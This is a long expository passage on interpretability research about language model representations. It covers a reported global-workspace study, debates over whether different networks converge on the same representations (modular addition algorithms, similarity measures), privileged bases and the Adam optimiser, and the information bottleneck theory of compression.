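Separate modules would need some way to share their results. Global workspace theory, an influential account of human consciousness, proposes that specialised processors in the brain work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether language models have something similar. They studied access, meaning what information is available to be used for,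 and took no position on subjective experience.

They took five properties from the theory. Information in the workspace can be reported, called up on instruction, used in step-by-step reasoning and passed to many different operations, and it makes up only a small part of all processing. They wrote that it was "not obvious" that language models should have such a structure. In the brain, the workspace is closely associated with recurrent loops, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. But a common format would let a model write an intermediate result once for many later circuits to read.

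They searched for the first property only. For each layer ℓ, they computed the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens. Multiplying this average by the model's output weights gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. On average, that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and also use it in safety audits. The candidate workspace consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

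The researchers then tested for all five properties, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by reading these directions or swapping one for another.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Model thinks of a sport; swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It reports rugby |
| Control | Model is told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the lens |
| Reasoning | Model counts the legs of "the animal that spins webs"; swap "spider" for "ant" | Answer changes from 8 to 6 |
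| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change to China's |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | It names a French author when asked for one, but continues the passage in Spanish |

The swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. In the tests of flexible use, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

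A comparison within single concepts is more persuasive. The researchers derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the candidate workspace and a part outside. The inside part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

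The lens selects for reportable directions, so finding them was expected. The other four properties could have been absent, but they are not fully independent of the selection. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that we should expect the lens to pick out directions with large internal effects. Wide influence is therefore weaker evidence of a single workspace than it looks. They consider the evidence strong that some representations are privileged in these ways, but not yet conclusive that these representations form one unified system.

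### A hub without modules

Some of the architecture that the theory describes was missing. Gurnee and colleagues found no clear evidence of self-contained modules outside the workspace. Information spread forward through the layers and to later tokens, with no recurrent loops. It was also unclear whether contents competed to enter the workspace, as they are thought to in the brain.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed these gaps in their commentary. Their first draft proposed a test for ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The researchers would vary the strength of a stimulus and see whether its representation switches on suddenly.

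An experiment added after that draft blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they jumped from one country to the other. This is the closest the study comes to a prediction made before its test, because the theory already included a description of what ignition should look like. However, abrupt switching may not be specific to a workspace, since Llama-3.1-8B also jumped between days of the week when researchers moved its activations around the ring.

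Dehaene and Naccache called the study "a landmark in consciousness research". They concluded that an analogue of the workspace had emerged because it was useful for flexible planning, although neither the architecture nor the training explicitly required it. They suggested that it may be a universal solution that brains and machines both reach. In their view, Claude has many of the ingredients that a functional account of consciousness requires. They also stressed that Claude lacks a body, lasting memories of events and self-sustaining activity, and urged caution about comparing it with the human mind.

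In the original theory, the workspace exists to connect modules. Language models seem to have something like the workspace without clear modules, so that reason for expecting a workspace doesn't apply to them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, gives a reason that doesn't depend on modules. A model that reasons in several steps has to keep intermediate results in the residual stream. If many circuits write and read the same concept, using one shared direction for it is efficient. Nanda had already suspected that such a working memory existed, but he published this argument alongside the results.

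## The prediction that different networks learn the same representation

Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that brains and machines both arrive at a workspace is one case of a broader argument. If a task has one best solution, or the world has one best description, then networks that learn well should all find it, whatever weights they start from. A researcher who had decoded one network's representations could then predict another's without examining it.

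The simplest form of the argument fails because the two skull networks had the same output but different internal representations. Something besides the outputs has to lead training to one solution, and the best-known versions of the argument differ on what that is.

### Circuits, abstractions and Plato

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks trained on similar data develop similar features and similar circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation). This claim, known as universality, assumes that training favors one implementation over others that work equally well. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* points out that universality lacks an operational definition, so it is unclear how alike two circuits must be to count as the same.

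John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis attributes this similarity to the structure of the world instead. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure capture almost everything about it that matters from a distance. Wentworth argues that most of the world has compact summaries like these, and that a wide range of learners, including people and AI systems, will find them. The hypothesis assumes that the environment determines which summaries are useful, and that the learners have similar uses for them. A learner that had to predict collisions between single molecules would need variables other than temperature and pressure.

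*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim, that networks trained on different kinds of data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, larger networks can reach good solutions that smaller ones miss, and networks tend to find simple fits to their data.

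They also derive the convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, its vectors satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together. The logarithm is the co-occurrence measure that explained the parallelograms in word embeddings. Because images and captions correspond one to one, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network therefore end up with the same products, and so the same distances between points. The coordinates remain free up to rotation, as they do for word embeddings.

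Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues mention that language may be unable to convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect image and language networks to converge only as far as their data share information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear which representation the networks converge to, because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation. The derivation does identify a representation, up to rotation, but only for the idealised world.

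### Adding on a clock

Small algebraic tasks test the prediction most precisely because researchers can work out nearly everything the trained network does. The most studied task is addition modulo p, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and others reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task with p = 113.

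The network places each number on a circle, much as language models do with the months. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where a is the number and w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the frequency. It then combines the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

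On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and each hour is 30°. To add 7 and 8, the network places 7 at 210° (cosine −0.87, sine −0.5) and 8 at 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.87). The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock.

With a single frequency, 2 and 4 score almost as well as the correct answer, 3. For p = 113, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. A second frequency helps because it can place neighbouring hours far apart. If k = 5, each hour moves the hand by 150°.

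| Possible answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 12 or 6 | 11 or 7 | 10 or 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The margin between the correct answer and the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers used between three and eight frequencies.

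Nanda and the others discovered this algorithm by reverse-engineering networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later reported it in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. This network also combined periodic features using these trigonometric identities.

### A second way to add

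Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that changes to a network's design and training settings could lead it to solve the same task with a different algorithm. They called this algorithm the Pizza and the original the Clock.

The Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of its two inputs. The Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle, which is easier for a network. Modulo 12, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3, but the average of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, while the average of 1 and 2 lies on the opposite side, at 45°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, and the later neurons map both slices to that answer.

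When the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and carries little information about the answer. With p = 113, the numbers 1 and 57 are almost opposite each other at the lowest frequency but almost coincide at twice that frequency, so a network that uses several frequencies can compensate. Researchers can also use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart, because the distance between the inputs affects the Pizza's scores but not the Clock's.

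A prediction that the networks arrange the numbers in circles would have been right about both kinds, but only one kind uses the Clock algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the two are versions of a single procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies until one candidate stands out. This description fits both algorithms, but it makes them the same only by being less precise. A researcher who wanted to edit one of these networks would still need to know whether it multiplies or averages.

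Multiplication modulo p is a better case for universality. Networks trained on it had seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of waves, which earlier researchers had fitted to the numbers in order of size. The numbers can also be ordered by exponent. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Relabelling the numbers this way made the transformer's code look orderly, as relabelling the colours did in Othello. The code used only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

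### Rearranging objects

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extended the Clock to other groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each operation by a matrix, so that combining two operations means multiplying their matrices. The Clock uses rotation matrices. Every finite group has a limited list of basic representations. A network should encode its inputs with matrices from these representations, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer.

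Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks learned features from the list of possibilities that group theory supplies. But which of these features a network learned, and in what order, varied from one training run to the next.

Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements and disputed the algorithm proposed for them. They argued that the networks used cosets, sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place". If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, their combination moves the first object to fifth place. With enough facts like this, a network can identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

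The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking for the predicted features, because "first goes to third" is itself a simple combination of the matrix entries, so weights that fit one account will often fit the other. Wilson Wu and colleagues later combined the accounts in a fuller description, which they tested by converting it into a mathematical guarantee of each network's accuracy. The guarantee was strong for some networks but not for others. Experts can disagree about the algorithm even in a network with one hidden layer, so a claim that two large models share an algorithm needs very good evidence.

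### Why waves?

Morwani and colleagues derived the waves by maximizing the margin for weights of a given total size. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Training with slight weight decay tends to increase it. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs.

Each neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. We can write each set as a sum of waves. Averaged over all inputs, each frequency's contribution to separating right answers from wrong ones is proportional to the product of its strengths in the three sets. A neuron therefore does best when all three sets are pure waves of the same frequency. If the squared weights in each set are split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to √½ and each product falls to (½)^(3/2), or about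 0.35, so the two together contribute only 0.71 of what a single frequency would.

The network as a whole should use every frequency. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and their scores add up to 56 for the correct answer and −½ for each wrong one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* recounts that the proof came after the discovery, so the proof explained a known result rather than predicting it, although little in it could have been adjusted to fit that result. Simple networks with one hidden layer do use all the frequencies. The transformers used far fewer, so even here the architecture affects how many features a network learns.

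### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't yet decode a large model this thoroughly, so they compare the geometry of its activations with that of other models. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, we list the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in one model, do the same in the other model, and count how many inputs appear on both lists:

overlap = average over inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

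Suppose a vision model places photographs of a cat, a dog, a wolf and a car at 0, 1, 1.5 and 5 along a line, while a language model places their captions at 0, 1, 3 and 10. If k = 1, the nearest neighbour in both models is the dog for the cat, the dog for the wolf and the wolf for the car. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the vision model and the cat in the language model, so the overlap is 3/4. Moving the car's caption from 10 to 100 would make no difference, because the overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest, not on how far away they are. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for n inputs, which is 1/3 here.

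Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as close together. They then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and more detailed captions increased the overlap further. The scores reached only 0.16, where chance is 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement or large differences.

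### When the sample grows

With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still overlapped by between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

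When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words.

They also tested Huh and colleagues' forecast that stronger language models would align better with vision models. This is one of the few predictions in the field that others have tested on models built after its publication. When strength was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend, and their alignment levelled off. The trend partly continued when strength was measured by tests closer to plain text prediction, but it disappeared with a million images and k still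 at 10.

### When the measure changes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even unrelated models get a positive score on another popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and that the score rises with the number of dimensions. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not just neighbours. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher when there are more layers to choose from. Larger models tend to have both more dimensions and more layers, so both effects raise their scores.

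To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, found the best score over all layers again, and repeated this many times to get a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

so a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a philosophical moral from the calibration result, that similarity scores can reflect spurious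 correlations and don't establish that two models represent the same thing.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the important difference is between relations and distances. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. This global measure also rose with the models' capacity. When they counted only shared links of similar length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

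Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tried to explain why these studies disagree. About 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' global measure mostly repeated the local one. Shi and colleagues also found a flaw in the calibration, which picks the best layer separately for the real and shuffled data. If the best real score, 0.5, comes from a layer where chance would give 0.2, but chance would give 0.4 in another layer, the calibration subtracts about 0.4 instead of 0.2. In the LLaMA-1 model family, this calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. That family had only three sizes, so neither figure is reliable by itself. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. It is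 therefore still unclear whether global geometry converges.

Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the BLOOMZ models and compared middle layers, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. Because the trend can reverse with these choices, it is weak support for the claim that all networks are converging on the same representation.

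### From outputs to algorithms

Models agree most closely in their outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten language models with different architectures. For each model, Picozzi measured how much the next-word probabilities differed between each pair of contexts, then checked whether these differences fell in the same order across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. The high agreement in outputs is close to what we should expect, because accurate models of the same language have to give similar probabilities. Their activations don't have to agree in this way, since a network can stretch them without changing its outputs.

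Shi and colleagues showed the effect of this freedom in a very simple network trained to compress and rebuild its input. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed closely on distances or neighbours, however large the sample. With weight decay, which rules out stretching and leaves only rotation, pairs agreed reliably with about 4,000 examples or more. The theory did less well in ordinary image networks. Shi and colleagues had registered a prediction that runs without weight decay would not reliably agree on neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed.

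They also compared two training objectives in an artificial world where theory predicts that networks will agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes. Before the runs, they calculated that 90% of pairs of networks would agree on the order for eight test inputs after about 14 billion examples. No pair agreed at 270 million examples, and 94 of 96 did at 17 billion. The sizes still differed, as predicted. Few forecasts about representations have been this exact, although the setting was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

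Language models share a good deal of geometry. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed, for example from a neutral phrase to one about the feelings a word evokes. They compared these movements across models using a version of CKA that corrects for the number of dimensions. The better a model did on a general knowledge test, the more closely its pattern of movements resembled that of the strongest model (a correlation of 0.78). Size mattered less. Better models may also have had better training data, so ability may not be the cause.

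The evidence for individual features is mixed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m trained from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones, so a direction found in one copy has no special meaning in another until someone aligns the two copies.

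McCann concludes that such models differ mainly by a rotation. This holds for the overall shape of the activations, but good reconstruction doesn't show that the features match. In a smaller network from the same study, an autoencoder rebuilt real activations only slightly better than random noise with the same mean and correlations. A stricter test is whether a feature becomes active on the same words in both copies. The rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

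The copies differed most in how their parts worked together. McCann trained the smaller network several times on nested brackets, aligned the copies, and used one copy to predict how much damage removing each component from another would do. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set beforehand, even though the copies' outputs were nearly identical. No one has run these tests on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

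The case for convergence is therefore good for outputs, fair for relations among inputs, partial for features and poor for algorithms. In modular addition, for example, one could have predicted from the task alone that a network would learn circles, but not how many, or whether it would use them in the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

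## Predictions from symmetry and optimal coding, and the training details they left out

McCann could turn one copy of Pythia's activations into another's with a rotation that looked random. The design of a transformer gives us reason to expect this, because a network can compute exactly the same thing whichever coordinates its residual stream uses. Researchers concluded from this symmetry that no single coordinate should stand out in a trained model, but in real language models some stand out a great deal. The argument correctly described which networks are possible but left out how training selects among them. Two other predictions, that networks compress their inputs and that they learn the same code for position that the brain uses, had similar problems.

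### Coordinates that should not matter

A layer reads the residual stream h by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Suppose we rotate the stream with a matrix R and rotate the weights to match:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh

The two rotations cancel, so the layer receives the same result as before. We can treat the matrices that write to the stream in the same way. In the toy network that encoded language and formality, formal French was (3, 3), and the last step read it with weights (1, 0), giving a score of 3. Rotating both by 45° clockwise moves formal French to (4.24, 0) and the weights to (0.71, −0.71), and the score is still 3.

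If the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a feature should be spread over all of them. In a residual stream of 1,280 numbers, the feature's component along each coordinate would typically be about 1/36 of its total length. But Tim Dettmers found that in large language models, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Coordinate axes that stand out like this form a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what causes it in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

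They first needed a measure that didn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off for "large", and chose kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

The averages run over the coordinates of one activation vector. Fourth powers magnify extreme values, so a few outliers raise the kurtosis sharply. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a normal distribution, so an arbitrary basis should give 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A value well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, since the features might follow a bell curve.

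In a language model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded the researchers' outlier threshold at least once. When the researchers randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

### Ruling out causes

One suspect was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it. The usual version treats coordinates individually, because it subtracts their average and gives each one its own adjustable scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated coordinates:

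output_i = α x_i / √(average of x²)

Here α is a single scale for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose small ones when adding them to large ones, so a network might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the finished model as in the equation above. Its error barely changed, and the difference was far smaller than the variation between training runs with different random starting weights.

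They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. The first used the same rotation every time a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the second used a different rotation each time. Both learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the coordinates where the layers do their calculations, the outliers reappeared in the first model and nearly vanished in the second. This suggests that large outliers need many layers working in the same coordinates.

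That left the optimiser as the strongest suspect. Most language models train with Adam, which Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, calls the default. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Adam also divides by the recent size of that weight's gradient:

change in weight i = −η m_i / (√v_i + ε)

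Here m_i is a running average of the weight's gradient, v_i is a running average of the squared gradient, η sets the step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

On the first step, Adam changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 3), Adam changes both equally, which is a step along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, which is a step along (0.8, 0.6) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent steps along (0.8, 0.6) in both coordinate systems. Adam's path through the possible networks therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

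### From suspicion to evidence

Elhage and colleagues had come to suspect Adam by ruling out other causes, but said that they could not conclusively blame it. A later informal experiment compared Adam with gradient descent directly, using each to train a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the neutral value of 3. It stayed at about 3 with gradient descent, although training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

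*S2D* (2026) cites two more findings that point to Adam. Rotating the coordinates in which Adam works removes outliers without harming performance, and making Adam's step sizes less specific to each parameter reduces them. But Adam may not be the only cause. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers to rescale their other activations. Models with a different built-in way to rescale had much smaller activations, even though they were still trained with Adam. Perhaps the architecture creates a use for very large values and Adam concentrates them in single coordinates, but these results don't establish this.

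Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimisers respect this kind of symmetry. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix, and let GQ be the same gradient after a rotation Q. An optimiser that uses only the current gradient respects every rotation exactly when its update has the form

update = H(GGᵀ) G

where H can be any function that turns one matrix into another. The rotation cancels inside GGᵀ, so the update simply rotates along with G. Gradient descent has this form. A rule that applies the same non-linear function to every entry of G separately does not, and Adam's first step is such a rule.

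Singh tested the theory on small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. An attention head compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices, and rotating both matrices leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that differed only by such rotations, so both networks in a pair computed exactly the same function at the start. Under gradient descent, they continued to match apart from rounding error. After a single step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of two networks separated by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training with Adam, the products inside their attention heads differed by 56%.

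The optimiser can also affect which solution training finds when many fit the data perfectly. In another test, Singh used nine optimisers to reconstruct a hidden 40×40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The four that respect rotations all came closer to the hidden matrix than the five that do not. Adam's error was 0.57, and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights reduced it to 0.20. A version that respected rotations but kept separate scales for the rows reduced it only to 0.46, so the broken symmetry explains about 30% of the difference between Adam and the shared-scale version.

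This theory explains how Adam can treat coordinates differently even when they make no difference to the error. It doesn't explain why features should line up with those coordinates, and it covers attention heads, not the outliers in the residual stream.

The original symmetry has held up well. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted fixed rotations into 12-layer language models, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. One could correctly predict from the symmetry that a transformer doesn't need special coordinates, but to predict that it won't have them, one also has to check that the optimiser treats all coordinates alike.

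### Fitting, then compressing

The information bottleneck theory makes a prediction about how much of its input a network keeps. Its central quantity is mutual information, I(X;T), which measures in bits how much a layer's activations T reveal about the input X. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a layer should keep what is relevant to the correct answer Y and discard the rest. Formally, it should minimise

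I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and two possible answers. Identifying the input takes 12 bits and identifying the answer takes at most 1, so a layer could discard at least 11 bits without making any mistakes.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) recounts that the theory predicted two phases of training, a fitting phase in which the layers gain information about the answer and a compression phase in which they lose irrelevant information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017, with compression lasting much longer. Unlike most successes in this field, this one followed a published prediction, although Tishby worked on both the prediction and the test. The theory also offered an explanation of why networks do well on new data, since a layer that has discarded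 irrelevant details can't overfit to them.

However, the training objective doesn't reward compression. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) calls the result surprising for this reason. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same error, even if one keeps all 12 bits of information about the input and the other keeps only 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the compression comes instead from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

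Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this account in 2018. The 2017 networks had used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. In networks with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the last layer was an exception because it used a function that flattens out at both ends. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Saxe and colleagues also found compression when every training step used the whole dataset, so random batches could not be the cause. They also built a simple linear network that did well on new data without compressing, as *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) describes.

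### What the bins measured

The choice of activation function matters because researchers measured information by dividing each neuron's range into bins and counting two activations as the same if they fell into the same bin. Suppose a neuron computes tanh(wx) for four equally likely inputs, x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the bins are 0.1 wide and the weight w grows during training.

| Weight | Activations | Bins occupied | Measured information |
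|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.4 | 0.38, 0.66, 0.83, 0.92 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | all above 0.99 | 1 | 0 bits |

The measured information rises and then falls, but the true value is always 2 bits, because the neuron's exact activation identifies the input at every weight. With ReLU, a larger weight spreads the activations further apart, and no compression appears.

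In an ordinary network, the input determines each activation exactly. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, explain that if the inputs vary continuously, the true mutual information is therefore infinite throughout training. Researchers get a finite estimate by binning the activations or blurring them in some other way. The drop they measure during "compression" is mainly a drop in the spread of the activations, which cluster together. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites work that treats "compression" and clustering as essentially equivalent. This clustering isn't the loss of information that the theory predicted, though it may be worth studying.

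### The defence of compression

Others defended part of the theory with better measurements. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to each network's activations and found compression even with activation functions that don't flatten out. The amount varied widely with the random starting weights, and weight decay increased it. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* measured information by training networks to decode the activations instead of sorting them into bins, and found compression in modern image models with ReLU-like functions. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions another study in which ReLU networks compressed when their inputs contained irrelevant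 information.

Results on compression still conflict. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh activations. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in the tanh networks came from randomness added during measurement, and reformulates the theory.

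Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem of infinite information by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, and the information it holds about the input is the entropy of those patterns. Estimating that entropy still takes a lot of data. Ten thousand test images are enough for about ten neurons, but twenty neurons have over a million possible patterns, so nearly every image may produce its own. The estimate is then about 13.3 bits, or log₂(10,000), whatever the true value is. Several earlier studies had used layers too wide for their data.

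They trained 375 networks and measured only the narrow layers, nearly all of them within the reliable range. In most experiments, a layer ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at its peak. This measure counts any fall from the peak, so it doesn't confirm a separate second phase. In their detailed examples, the information was highest at the very start.

Compression had no consistent link with accuracy. The theory implies that layers with less information do better on new data. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between information and accuracy was −0.76 with one architecture, which fits the theory, but 0.78 with another. On the dataset from 2017, the more compressed layers were less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can also lose information by becoming useless for the task.

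Compression happens in some networks, depending on the architecture, the data and the weight decay. The theory describes the layer that would be best if the goal were to minimise information, but the networks weren't trained to do that. For example, some networks keep a sentence's tense even when it can't help with their task.

### A code found in brains

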